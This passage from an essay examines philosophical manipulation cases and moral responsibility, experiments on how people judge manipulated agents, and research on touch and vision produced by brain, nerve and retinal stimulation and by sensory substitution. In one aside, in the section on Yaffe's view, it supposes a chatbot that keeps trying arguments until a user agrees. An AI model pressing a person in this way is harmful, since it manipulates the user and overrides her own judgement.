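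Pereboom's argument works only if the button is no worse for Plum's responsibility than the upbringing, which presumably reached him through speech and example. So someone who is worried about brain implants can't accept the argument and also cite the button as proof that neural influence is especially bad for responsibility.

### A designed zygote and a changed character

Alfred Mele devised a case with no brain intervention. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the universe to create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Many people think Ernie is not responsible, or is less responsible than Bernie, an identical man whose zygote formed in the usual way. John Martin Fischer disagrees. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he considers a couple who conceive Ernie with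 a similarly specific plan for him and argues that such distant intentions do not affect what the adult Ernie is responsible for.

Mele's other well-known cases involve adults whose values change overnight. Chuck enjoys killing and worked hard to rid himself of any reservations about it. Sally is one of the kindest people alive. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's but leave her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon.

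When they act, Sally and Chuck have much the same values and can reason equally well. If Chuck is responsible and Sally isn't, the difference must lie in how they came to be that way. Mele accordingly holds that an agent is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
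- Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically transformed them.
- She now either can't bring herself to refrain or could refrain only because of values that the manipulation gave her.

This is a negative requirement, since a person must lack a certain kind of history but doesn't need to have any history at all. Mele doesn't require a history because he can't rule out that an agent could come into existence fully formed and be responsible for the first thing she does.

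Mele's condition covers only drastic changes, and he is much less concerned about small ones. He imagines a man who has given up snacks and feels a few urges a day that he can always resist. A manipulator adds about one more a day by flashing subliminal messages, and the man gives in to roughly 5% of these. Mele finds it implausible that the man's responsibility for eating depends on whether an urge arose normally or came from the manipulator. A company that made its users slightly hungrier could probably argue that they are likewise responsible for what they eat, but it would still have to explain why it tampered with their appetites.

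John Christman's historical account of autonomy gives more weight to the person's own attitude. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if she didn't resist how it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention, provided nothing impaired her ability to reflect. Sally would surely have resisted if she had watched the psychologists at work. This test seems better suited than Mele's to gradual influences, because it can apply to a liking that grew over a year. But it is harder to use, because it depends on guessing how someone would have reacted to a process she never saw.

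### Accepting that Plum is responsible

Michael McKenna takes what philosophers call the hard line, which means he doesn't accept that manipulation excuses Plum. He goes through Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary deterministic world. McKenna argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible there. If no relevant difference separates each case from the next, that person should be equally undecided about the case with the button.

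McKenna supports this with examples of real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, such as some new parents and religious converts. Nobody thinks that a man who became devoted to his daughter the moment he saw her has an excuse for what he does out of devotion. McKenna also offers a softer conclusion, that victims of sudden manipulation may be fully responsible for what they do next but, unlike most people, aren't responsible for the character they act from.

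The comparison with parenthood is helpful but inexact, because a new father's affection usually grows alongside his old values, whereas Sally has lost all her important ones. Still, the reversal shows that Pereboom's series doesn't favour either conclusion, because it implies only that the four cases should get the same verdict.

### Finding a difference between the cases

Soft-line replies accept that the manipulated person has an excuse but deny that ordinary people share it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. People make a process their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means coming to see themselves, on appropriate evidence, as agents whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame. Fischer thinks Plum could meet this requirement in the design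 case, but that the button prevents him from owning his reasoning.

Pereboom replies with a version in which the button has a weaker effect. Suppose the neuroscientists calculate that Plum will kill if they add exactly 15 units of egoism, so they add 15. If he had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, that amount would not have been enough and he would have refrained. So the influence isn't irresistible, and Plum is still using his ordinary reasoning. Bad smells and disappointing news also push people towards behaving badly, and nobody concludes that their reasoning is no longer their own. Pereboom argues that if the button makes Plum's reasoning no longer his own, then any momentary outside influence would do the same.

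This seems right about ownership, and it is a problem for the view that reaching the brain directly is enough to make a mental process someone else's. It is less clear that Plum still has no responsibility when the push is this modest. Pereboom answers that the neuroscientists have calculated correctly and the result is guaranteed.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, sort most other soft-line replies into two kinds. On bypassing views, Sally has an excuse because the change bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, such as her ability to assess, endorse and sustain her values. On manipulator-focused views, she has an excuse because she is subject to another agent's will.

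Each family of views has trouble with a case that the other can explain. Diana did all her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass, so a bypassing view gives no grounds for excusing him. Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally, undergoes the same change because of an electromagnetic storm over her house. No one manipulated her, so a manipulator-focused view gives no grounds for excusing her. Most people would probably give up their verdict on Ernie more readily than their verdict on Natalie, which favours the bypassing family.

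Gideon Yaffe's manipulator-focused view nevertheless identifies a difference between a manipulator and a storm, which is that a manipulator can respond when the person starts to change. He compares a prisoner whom someone raises in a dark room to be docile with one who ends up in similar conditions by bad luck. If the unlucky prisoner starts to develop differently, no one stops him. If the manipulated prisoner does, his captor corrects him, so fewer lives are open to him. De Marco and Cyr object that this can't be the full explanation, since Sally would have the same excuse if the psychologists had died as soon as they finished. But this kind of persistence is a serious concern when an influence continues over time, as it would with a stimulator that adjusts itself until the user complies or a chatbot that tries one argument after another until she agrees.

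### What drives people's judgements

These arguments rely heavily on intuitions, and several researchers have tested which features of the stories produce those intuitions. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven online experiments with 480 people in each. Every participant read one short story in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee, a businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man named Cedric hits his head and dies. Participants rated each character's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

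In the first experiment, the businessman received an average rating of 3.52 when the tourist dropped a pill that made the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He received 5.74 when a pigeon dropped a nut instead and he deliberately killed Cedric to avoid being scalded. The later experiments added the tourist's human features one at a time. The businessman's rating did not differ significantly depending on whether the first cause was a human or an animal, whether the tourist dropped the nut on purpose, or whether the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do. The rating was slightly lower when the tourist intended the businessman's action. It was also slightly lower when the tourist intended Cedric's death, at least when the businessman intended it too.

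The last experiment comes closest to testing whether the route of influence matters. The tourist intended the whole chain of events in both versions, but in one he changed the businessman's surroundings and in the other he bypassed the businessman's normal reasoning.

| Rating of a person who intended the death | Surroundings changed | Reasoning bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four measures | 5.42 | 3.63 |
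| Moral responsibility | 5.48 | 3.58 |
| Free will | 5.23 | 2.78 |

Murray and Lombrozo conclude that people hold a manipulated person less responsible mainly when the manipulation bypasses his reasoning. They think this damages Pereboom's argument, because determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, so a person whose reasoning was bypassed differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

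The result somewhat supports the idea that writing to the brain is different, but it doesn't show that the neural route itself makes the difference. The bypassing methods included drugs as well as subliminal sounds, which travel through the ears, and they were compared with hot coffee rather than an argument. The two businessmen also differ in character. One would rather kill a stranger than be scalded, while the other wants to kill because of a pill. Readers may blame the first man more because his choice reveals what he was already like.

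In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) found evidence for an explanation of that kind. He compared how people judged a killing when a scientist had manipulated the killer and when the scientist never carried out his plan to do so. How readily people called the manipulated man unfree depended on whether they thought he was psychologically impaired. Sripada had proposed that manipulation might cause such impairments in two ways, by corrupting the information a person relies on and by giving him attitudes at odds with his deeper self. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, notes that Rose and colleagues think the statistical method was flawed, and that Cova and Naar think the model makes the wrong predictions. If corrupted information does matter, though, it is at least as much an objection to speech as to electrodes, since lying is the easiest way to corrupt what someone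 believes.

Feltz (2013), as summarised by Murray and Lombrozo, tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people rated all four differently, so ordinary people don't share the view that nothing relevant changes between them. He also found that people excused someone significantly less when a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than when another person had. Both the tumour and the human manipulator act on the brain, which suggests that people also care whether someone intended the effect.

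### Replacing the neurosurgeon with a speaker

In most of these stories, somebody not only intervenes in the brain but also secretly intends the result and uses a method that is certain to work. Everyday speech usually has neither of these last two features to the same degree. So when a reader recoils from the neurosurgeon, it is impossible to tell how much of the reaction is to the brain intervention itself. A fair comparison needs a speaker who has the same hidden aim and is just as certain to succeed.

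*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. When her professor fails to persuade her to spend all her time studying, he orders neuroscientists to secretly change her values. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and stays home.

Suppose instead that the professor is a perfect persuader, and that Beth ends up with exactly the same values. In one version he succeeds because he finds true and relevant considerations, answers all her doubts, and would have failed if the case for studying had been weak. In another he has a spellbinding voice and could just as easily have talked her into giving up her degree. The main theories would judge her decision to stay at home roughly as follows:

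| What matters for responsibility | Neuroscientists | Good arguments | Spellbinding voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she endorses the desire | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Whether factors beyond her control determined it | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Whether another agent controls the outcome | Reduced | Reduced, if he would have persisted until she agreed | Reduced |
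| Whether the change bypassed her judgement | Probably reduced | Responsible | Reduced if she can't assess what he says |
| Whether the process is hers and responds to reasons | Probably reduced | Responsible | Probably reduced |

Frankfurt and Pereboom disagree about Beth, but both treat the brain intervention and the speech alike. McKenna would too, if he applied his reversal to all three versions. The manipulator-focused view may have the unwelcome result of reducing Beth's responsibility even when she has listened to good arguments from a persistent teacher. Its defenders would need to explain why teaching is different, and the natural explanation is that teaching engages her judgement, which brings them close to the bypassing view.

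The neuroscientists differ from the good arguments only in the last two rows, and in both rows the spellbinding voice matches the neuroscientists. Christman's test would probably group the three the same way. Beth refused when the professor first argued with her, so she would hardly have welcomed the surgery, but she can follow good arguments as they change her mind. Mele's condition doesn't settle Beth's case, because she valued her studies all along. But it could excuse Sally even if a speaker had changed her, because it is worded in terms of manipulation, not surgery.

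Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, comes closest to treating the neural route as special. He argues that when someone directly manipulates Plum, the resulting process isn't an exercise of Plum's intentional agency at all, because its causes run through another agent in a deviant way. But a professor's words also involve another agent, so the argument needs an account of what makes one causal chain deviant and the other normal. If the difference is that Beth can assess the words, then her judgement is again what matters.

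These verdicts concern whether Beth is responsible for staying at home, not whether the professor has wronged her. Fischer suggests that intuitions about manipulated people may be about their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. On that view, Beth could be fully responsible for missing the trip and still have a serious complaint against the professor. An implant user would usually care more about whether they had been wronged than whether they were responsible.

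The imaginary cases are also a poor guide to real devices because the interventions in them are guaranteed to succeed. De Marco, writing about brain interventions to stop people reoffending, argues that the better an intervention works, the more likely it is to reduce free action, other things being equal. A stimulator that shifts someone's mood slightly might therefore leave her more responsible for what she does next than a speaker whom almost nobody can resist would.

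## What people feel when electrodes deliver a sensation

The neurosurgeons in the thought experiments can give someone any desire they like. Real electrodes are much better at the simpler task of making a person feel a touch or see a spot of light. An evoked touch is an awkward case for Bublitz's definition because the person can still wonder what she felt. Whether people wonder about this depends partly on what the sensation is like.

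### Place, strength and quality

The part of the cortex that handles touch contains a map of the body. Some neurons respond when something presses the index finger, and others nearby respond to the palm. A current near the index-finger neurons makes a person feel something on that finger, even if a spinal injury has blocked signals from the finger to the brain. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, call the area where the person feels the sensation its projected field. Where surgeons place the electrode array largely determines which parts of the hand these sensations can reach, and researchers then choose among the array's electrodes.

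How strong a sensation feels depends mainly on amplitude, the size of the current. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, found that more current always felt stronger, as did a longer burst of pulses. The effect of pulse frequency depended on the electrode, though they had expected faster pulses to feel stronger. They tested 29 electrodes in one man, and frequency clearly changed the strength of the sensation on 20 of them. Eight of these produced the strongest sensation at 300 pulses a second, seven at 100 and five at 20, so raising the frequency on those last five made the touch fainter.

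Frequency also changes what the touch feels like. At 20 pulses a second, many electrodes produced pressure, tapping or a "sparkle", while at 100, some produced buzzing or a sharp feeling. The same setting could therefore feel like pressure at one site and vibration at another.

The neural engineer Takashi Kozai offers a possible explanation in *We Learned to Read. We Never Learned to Write* (2026). He says that cells that quieten their neighbours keep up with fast pulses better than cells that excite them, so a higher frequency can suppress the activity it was meant to produce. A stronger current also activates different cells, as well as more of them, because it spreads along fibres that pass the electrode. This fits a result in *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation*, where some electrodes in a paralysed person could produce either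 touch or a sense of the arm's position. The position sensations were associated with stronger currents, whatever the frequency.

Timing makes more complicated sensations possible. *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex* (2025) reports that participants felt an edge when researchers stimulated several electrodes whose projected fields lined up on the hand. Stimulating electrodes in sequence can make a touch seem to move. The two participants reported an edge like the end of a table, then curved letters and movement across the fingers, according to Popular Science's *Brain-connected implants help paralyzed patients feel objects and shapes*. None of these sensations lasts if the current stays constant. Hu and colleagues note that an evoked touch can fade within a minute of continuous stimulation.

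### Stimulating nerves instead

People who have lost a hand usually still have the nerves that served it, so researchers can stimulate those nerves instead of the brain. *Frequency Shapes the Quality of Tactile Percepts Evoked through Electrical Stimulation* (Graczyk, Christie and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of seven amputees who had electrodes wrapped around nerves in an arm or a leg. Six of them described the sensations by choosing from a list of 30 words.

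Frequency had a more regular effect here than in the cortex. Below about 50 pulses a second, faster pulses felt faster, and people often chose "tapping" or "pulsing". Above that, the separate beats merged. The most common words were "tingling", which people chose on 49% of trials, "buzzing" (28%) and "electrical" (26%). When people compared other frequencies with 100 pulses a second, nobody could reliably tell which was faster. Each person used similar words for different electrodes, whereas in the cortex the quality of the sensation varied a good deal between electrodes.

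Nerve stimulation needs a working connection from the nerve to the brain, so it can't replace cortical stimulation for everyone. Most research on touch after spinal cord injury therefore uses cortical stimulation.

### A cat, an apple, a towel, toast and a key

Researchers usually stimulate, ask what the person felt, change one setting and ask again. Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025), in *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, let the people with the implants do the tuning. Three men with tetraplegia, which is paralysis affecting all four limbs, saw a picture of one of five objects on a tablet. When a man stroked the picture with his left hand, three electrodes came on one after another and he felt something move across his right hand. He then adjusted four settings until the sensation suited the object:

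- **Amplitude**, the size of the current.
- **Frequency**, the number of pulses a second.
- **Biomimetic factor**, how much stronger the current was when contact began and ended than in between.
- **Drag**, how long each electrode stayed on after the touch had moved past its part of the picture, so that one sensation blurred into the next.

Each setting had ten levels, which gives 10,000 combinations. The men changed the settings by moving two cursors, but they didn't know which direction controlled which setting. The computer also shuffled the controls before every attempt, so the men couldn't memorize a cursor position for the cat and had to rely on what they felt.

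At the end of each session, the tablet replayed the sensations with a grey rectangle in place of the picture, and the man said which object each one matched. The researchers also trained a classifier, a simple statistical program, to predict the object from the settings alone, and tested it on examples left out of its training. With five objects, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| | P2 | C1 | P3 |
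|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per attempt | 7.3 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Share of the possible settings explored | 22% | 19% | 6% |
| Classifier's accuracy from the settings | 34% | 37% | 21% |
| Man's own accuracy without pictures, same day | 36% | 37% | 22% |
| Man's own accuracy weeks later | 22% | 25% | 19% |

Participants P2 and C1 did nearly twice as well as guessing on the day, but were still wrong almost two times in three. P3 did no better than chance. Verbaarschot and colleagues think he probably didn't explore enough settings, though his electrodes may also have offered a narrower range of sensations. When the researchers replayed a selection of the sensations three to seventeen weeks later, none of the men did better than chance overall, although each still recognised two or three of the 15 consistently.

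When P2 and C1 misidentified an object, they often confused it with one that feels similar. Their answers were right about whether the object was soft or hard 66% and 81% of the time, respectively, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the stimulation seems to have conveyed something like softness, but not reliably the specific object, such as a cat.

Their descriptions were much more vivid than one would expect from these scores. C1 said one sensation was "just like petting a cat", with silkiness, resistance and some warmth. P3 said he had found the perfect apple, which he described as light, smooth, and a little cool and wet. P3 was more satisfied with his sensations than P2 was, even though he couldn't recognise most of them later.

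The picture may have supplied some of this detail. When the men rated how the replayed sensations felt, P3's ratings changed significantly once he could see an object he thought matched, while those of P2 and C1 did not. Verbaarschot and colleagues reply that people stroking a real cat can see it too, and have learned over a lifetime what to call the feeling. That is fair, but a real cat feels furry even to someone who can't see it. For someone whose sensations are as vague as P3's, controlling the picture may influence what he feels as much as controlling the current does.

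The men's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. C1 and P3 were 92% to 100% certain of their answers whether they were right or wrong. Only P2 was noticeably more certain when he was right, with a median certainty of 63%, compared with 51% when he was wrong.

Three people is a very small sample, but only about seven people in the world had suitable implants at the time. Much of our knowledge of these sensations comes from the same few volunteers.

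### Imitating a real touch

When something presses on the skin, neurons in the touch cortex fire in a strong burst at first contact, quieten while the pressure lasts, and fire strongly again on release. Older stimulation patterns raise the current as the pressure increases, without reproducing these bursts. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether copying the bursts makes the touch feel more natural.

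The three men in this trial could still feel touch at the base of the thumb. A machine pressed there for a second, and then the electrodes produced two touches of similar strength, one from each kind of pattern, in random order. Each man had to say which felt more like the real press. Nobody told him that there were only two patterns or how they differed.

The biomimetic pattern, which copied natural activity, did better than the older pattern on 9 of 28 electrodes, or 32%. The older pattern did better on three, and the other 16 showed no clear difference. The researchers then tried a more elaborate version with two of the men, spreading the bursts over four neighbouring electrodes and changing the frequency as well as the current. This version did better on 75% of the electrode groups and worse on none.

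This is good evidence that closer imitation helps, but it doesn't show how close the imitation came. The men only chose the better of two artificial touches, and both could have felt quite unlike the real one. One man said a sensation felt "more focal like an actual poke", with a clear start and stop. Another said the double bump was usually, but not always, similar to the machine's press.

### Points of light

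Stimulating the visual cortex produces phosphenes, which are spots or lines of light. Kozai recalls a 52-year-old woman with 80 electrodes over this part of her brain, who in 1968 compared her first phosphene to a star in the sky. He thinks progress since then has been disappointing because researchers expected phosphenes to behave like pixels. Producing all the phosphenes in a shape at once doesn't reliably create a picture. Stimulating electrodes in sequence to trace the shape works far better.

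Hu and colleagues describe a completely blind person who could distinguish simple shapes and letters and could find objects by moving their head while a camera controlled the stimulation. Nobody has yet produced stable, general vision this way.

Surgeons in Chicago have given a visual implant to a third person. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that Rush University Medical Center announced the operation on 29 October 2026. The device has 544 electrodes on 34 small wireless stimulators. Its developers compare the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander. People with the implant can't use it to recognise faces or read, and they still need a cane or a guide dog.

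No one had received Neuralink's visual implant, Blindsight, by the start of December 2026. On 1 November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* reported that Musk had said the implant was ready and waiting only for regulators. A month later he said the first operation was coming soon. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) adds that Neuralink had published no human results and had no vision trial on the main US trial register. On 4 December, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) also described the first operation as still to come.

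Implants in the eye are further ahead, at least for people whose blindness starts there. In July 2026 the European Union approved the sale of Prima, a chip that surgeons place under the retina to treat advanced macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sends images to the chip as near-infrared light, which the chip converts into electrical signals (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). Max Hodak, who runs the company that makes Prima, says that one patient has finished a 300-page novel, though he compares the view to looking through a straw.

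That reader is in the same position as the cochlear implant user who hears "take a break". Electrodes deliver the novel, but she reads it as text and can think the plot is silly.

### Whose touch is it?

People with touch implants usually feel the sensation in their own hand. Nathan Copeland, who is paralysed, was the first person to have electrode arrays in both the motor cortex and the touch cortex. "It feels like my fingers are getting touched or pushed," he said in WTTW's *Paralyzed Man Regains Sense of Touch with Robotic Arm*, though he added that the sensation sometimes felt electrical.

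Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Allows Paralyzed Man to Feel His Hand Again* reported that in the first tests, a paralyzed man called the touch he felt "possibly natural" on 93% of trials and never chose "totally natural" or "totally unnatural". Five years later he told UPMC, the medical centre involved in the research, that the sensation wasn't natural and felt like pressure and a gentle tingle. By then he was very familiar with it, and it was still useful. Hu and colleagues list a study in which touch feedback improved one person's control of a brain–computer interface.

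The sensation could also be almost convincing. In *This Brain-Controlled Robotic Arm Can Twist, Grasp—and Feel*, he describes staring at his hand during stimulation and thinking that it "really feels like someone could be poking right there", even though he knew that a machine was causing the feeling.

### Something to interpret

Copeland used his judgement in a small way when he felt a poke, stared at his hand to check whether anyone was poking him, and saw that nobody was. The men with the tablet judged their sensations at greater length. P2 and C1 typically spent six or seven minutes on a single sensation, rejecting one version after another because it wasn't enough like toast. This is evidence against the view that all stimulation of the brain bypasses judgement. The current bypassed the skin and the spinal cord, but it gave the men something they could feel and assess, and tingling or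 buzzing often made the sensations easy to recognise as artificial.

An obvious weakness of this evidence is that everyone knew when to expect the current. In the trial by Hobbs and colleagues, a green cross appeared on a monitor for each evoked touch and a purple one for each real press. These experiments can't show whether a person would recognise an evoked touch that arrived without warning while she was cooking dinner. C1 and P3's misplaced certainty also suggests that people can misjudge a percept even when they are paying close attention to it.

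Stimulating the touch cortex may also affect people in ways they have no chance to interpret. Hu and colleagues mention an experiment in which stimulation designed around the pathway from touch cortex to motor cortex changed grip force without any training. In rodents and primates, prolonged, repeated stimulation has enlarged parts of the brain's map of the body, although the map gradually recovered after the stimulation stopped.

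### Crude hardware

The artificial feel could easily be a fault of current devices, and if so, it would offer no lasting protection. According to *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, engineers typically designed the arrays for recording, and neighbouring electrodes may activate many of the same neurons. People also described nerve stimulation as tingling and electrical, even though those signals reach the brain along the usual route from the limb. So the strangeness probably comes from making many neurons fire together in an unnatural pattern, whether the stimulation is in the brain or a nerve.

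Hobbs and colleagues found that better patterns already reduce it, and researchers could also try more precise targets. *Biological and bionic hands* points out that different neurons in the touch cortex respond to edges, curves, texture and the direction of movement, so a device might convey those features by stimulating the right ones. It cites as encouraging evidence an experiment on sight by William Newsome and colleagues, in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Stimulating neurons tuned to one direction made the monkeys more likely to choose that direction. For touch, *Neuroprosthetics* credits Romo and colleagues with showing in 1998 that stimulation could imitate a real flutter on a monkey's skin.

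Monkeys can't report whether anything felt odd, so neither experiment proves that the imitation was convincing. But the dots experiment is more worrying than anything in the human touch trials, because the stimulation affected a judgement the animal was already making about something it could really see. If it works in people as it seems to in monkeys, a person might feel no separate buzz and simply think the dots were going left.

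Progress could still be slow. Hu and colleagues say that even the best current stimulation patterns don't come close to the activity that natural touch produces across a population of neurons, and Kozai says researchers can choose a pattern without knowing what it will feel like. Hobbs and colleagues want touches that people can't distinguish from real ones, because these would need "minimal learning or interpretation". That would greatly help someone trying to pick up an egg with a robotic hand.

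It would also remove the easiest way to tell the implant's touches from ordinary ones. A woman who felt a perfect tap on the shoulder could still turn round, see nobody there and decide to ignore it, but she would only check if she had some reason to suspect the implant. A manufacturer could leave a slight tingle in any touch that an AI sent as a message, and keep the natural version for the robotic hand. She would then know where the message came from, though she might not give it less weight.

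## Sensory substitution as a middle case

A tingle can mark a touch as artificial only while the person still notices the tingle. In the late 1960s, blind people without implants learned to use a camera that controlled a grid of vibrators against their backs. Some reported that they stopped noticing the buzzing and became aware of the objects in front of the camera instead.

Sensory substitution delivers information usually carried by one sense through another that still works. The signal reaches the brain through healthy skin or ears, much as printed text reaches it through healthy eyes. But a practised user may no longer have to work out what the signal means.

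### From a picture to a buzz or a sound

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built their first system into a dental chair. According to the excerpts from their 1969 report in *A vision substitution system*, the back of the chair held 400 vibrators in a 20 by 20 grid, 12 millimetres apart. The user aimed a television camera on a tripod, and wherever the picture was bright, the vibrator at the matching point buzzed against their back.

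A dental chair isn't portable, so later versions stimulated smaller areas of the body. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) describes a grid of 12 by 12 electrodes on a thin plastic strip that rests on the tongue. The tongue is sensitive and saliva conducts electricity, so the display needs only about 3% of the voltage that a fingertip would. Unlike the chair, it can also convey shades of grey.

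Other devices use hearing. The best known is The vOICe, which the engineer Peter Meijer developed in the early 1990s. Its software scans a picture from left to right and turns it into a short burst of sound. Higher points in the picture have a higher pitch, and brighter points are louder.

Moon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, used a similar code on tiny pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, each of which became a one-second sound with pitches between 80 and 7,600 hertz. Suppose the picture is a bright capital L on a black background, so that the left-hand column and the bottom row are lit:

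1. The software starts with the left-hand column. All eight pixels are bright, so the listener hears all eight pitches together for an eighth of a second.
2. In each of the other seven columns only the bottom pixel is bright, so the lowest pitch continues alone for the remaining seven-eighths of a second.

An L is therefore a brief chord followed by a low hum. On the vibrating chair, the same picture would be a line of buzzing down one side of the back and another across the bottom, both at once. The buzzing keeps the shape of an L but the sound doesn't, so a listener who didn't know the code would have no reason to think of a letter.

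### What practice changes

In *Seeing with the skin*, White, Saunders and colleagues (1970) tested the chair on 30 blind people and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. When the camera was fixed and nobody corrected their mistakes, users were still close to chance at identifying a circle, a square and a triangle after 60 attempts. Once they could sweep the camera across the shapes and were told when they were wrong, they reached 100% accuracy within 54 attempts and answered in a second or less.

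Everyday objects were harder. Seven people blind from birth each spent over 40 hours in the chair, learning to identify about 25 things, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take them up to 15 minutes to identify, but by the fifth time they met it, they could often name it within 10 seconds. Each additional object also took less time to learn than the ones before. They could describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. One of them, a psychologist, had taught students for years that things look bigger as they come closer, but he had never experienced this until he felt an image grow on his back as an object approached the camera.

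Recent experiments with sound show the beginning of this process more closely. Moon and colleagues taught 63 blindfolded sighted adults to recognise simple shapes from sounds over two weeks. People who learned the shapes in stages, with regular review, took an average of 3.8 seconds after the sound ended to answer correctly. Those who went through the full set in sequence took 5.1 seconds. Both times were several times longer than the sound itself.

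Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound*, asked 60 sighted adults how they interpreted the sounds. Nineteen said they listened for pitch and worked out a position from it, and 12 said they tried to build a mental picture. Both strategies involve slow, deliberate interpretation.

They had only half an hour of training, though, and nobody in either experiment practised for anything like 40 hours. The evidence that interpretation later becomes automatic is mainly falling response times and users' descriptions of their experience. Bach-y-Rita's group wrote that information seemed to come from in front of the camera and no longer from the vibrators. Researchers call this distal attribution, which means experiencing a signal that arrives at the skin or ears as coming from a distant object.

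White and colleagues also reported evidence that depends less on users' descriptions. When a sudden turn of the zoom lever made the image swell, some users ducked, apparently reacting as if something were flying at them before they had time to consider that it was only the zoom. The observation was informal, though. A sudden burst of vibration across the back might make anybody flinch, and the researchers didn't report a comparison with a burst that represented nothing.

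### How good is the evidence for the shift?

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, note that much of the philosophical discussion relies on a single user, Guarniero, who wrote that "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". He was a philosophy student, so he probably had some idea why his answer was philosophically interesting. He also claimed less than people often report, saying that objects had a top and bottom and a left and right, but no depth.

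Writers also disagree about how long the shift takes. Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, say it can happen within a few minutes, while *From Sensory Substitution to Perceptual Supplementation* puts it at around fifteen hours. *The Unfolding Space Glove*, a study of a device that turns a scene into vibrations on the hand, found no clear sign of it after two hours of wear. The gap is suspiciously large, and some of it may come from counting different things as the shift, since a person can conclude that there's a cup in front of her long before she experiences the cup as being there.

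Most accounts agree that the user has to control the camera. White and colleagues found that people described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed and objects in front of them when they moved it. They suggested that a signal seems to come from a stable outside world if and only if it changes in step with the user's movements. This is plausible because, if the pattern slides the other way every time someone turns her head, a stationary world is a good explanation of what she feels.

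But movement doesn't seem to be enough. In 1986, Epstein and colleagues put a camera on people's heads and a vibrating display on one finger without explaining the device. The participants realised that their movements affected the vibration but never guessed that it came from distant objects.

Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, repeated the idea with sound. They blindfolded 60 students, hid a webcam on top of their headphones and sat them in a dark room with a glowing object. After 20 minutes of moving about, the students scored seven possible explanations of the sounds from 0 to 10. Those whose movements controlled the sound gave an average of 5.3 to explanations that involved such a link and 1.4 to those that didn't. Students who heard recordings of other people's sessions showed the opposite pattern. So people detected the link easily, but the explanation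 they rated highest, at 6.4 on average, was that sensors on the head and hand were turning their positions directly into sound, and the true explanation, a camera filming an object, never came first.

The students were rating theories, and a person might hear something "out there" without guessing how the equipment works. They also had far less practice than the people in the dental chair. Still, the result suggests that some of the effect the early reports credited to movement came from being told about the camera. Someone who knows that the buzzing represents a cup on a table can more easily experience it as a cup.

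### Seeing, touching or reading?

Hurley and Noë think the trained user of the chair has an experience much like vision. The signals go from the skin to the part of the brain that handles touch both before and after training, yet the user's experience seems to change. They argue that neither the sense organ nor the brain area can therefore determine what an experience is like.

They propose that it depends on how sensations change as a person moves, and on her practical grasp of those changes. When she walks towards an object, its image on her back grows. When she turns left, the image swings to the right, and an object disappears when it passes behind another. Vision follows these rules, but ordinary touch doesn't, because a hand has to reach an object to feel it. A user who has mastered the rules is using her back to explore the room in a visual way.

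Others, including the philosopher Ned Block, hold that the experience is still touch. An experiment by Kupers and colleagues, which Deroy and Auvray describe, gives this some support. The researchers magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of blind people before and after training with a tongue display. Before training, nobody felt a touch. After it, three of the eight who had gone blind early in life and one of the five who had gone blind later felt something on the tongue. Training had apparently connected the visual cortex to the task, but these four people felt a touch when it was stimulated.

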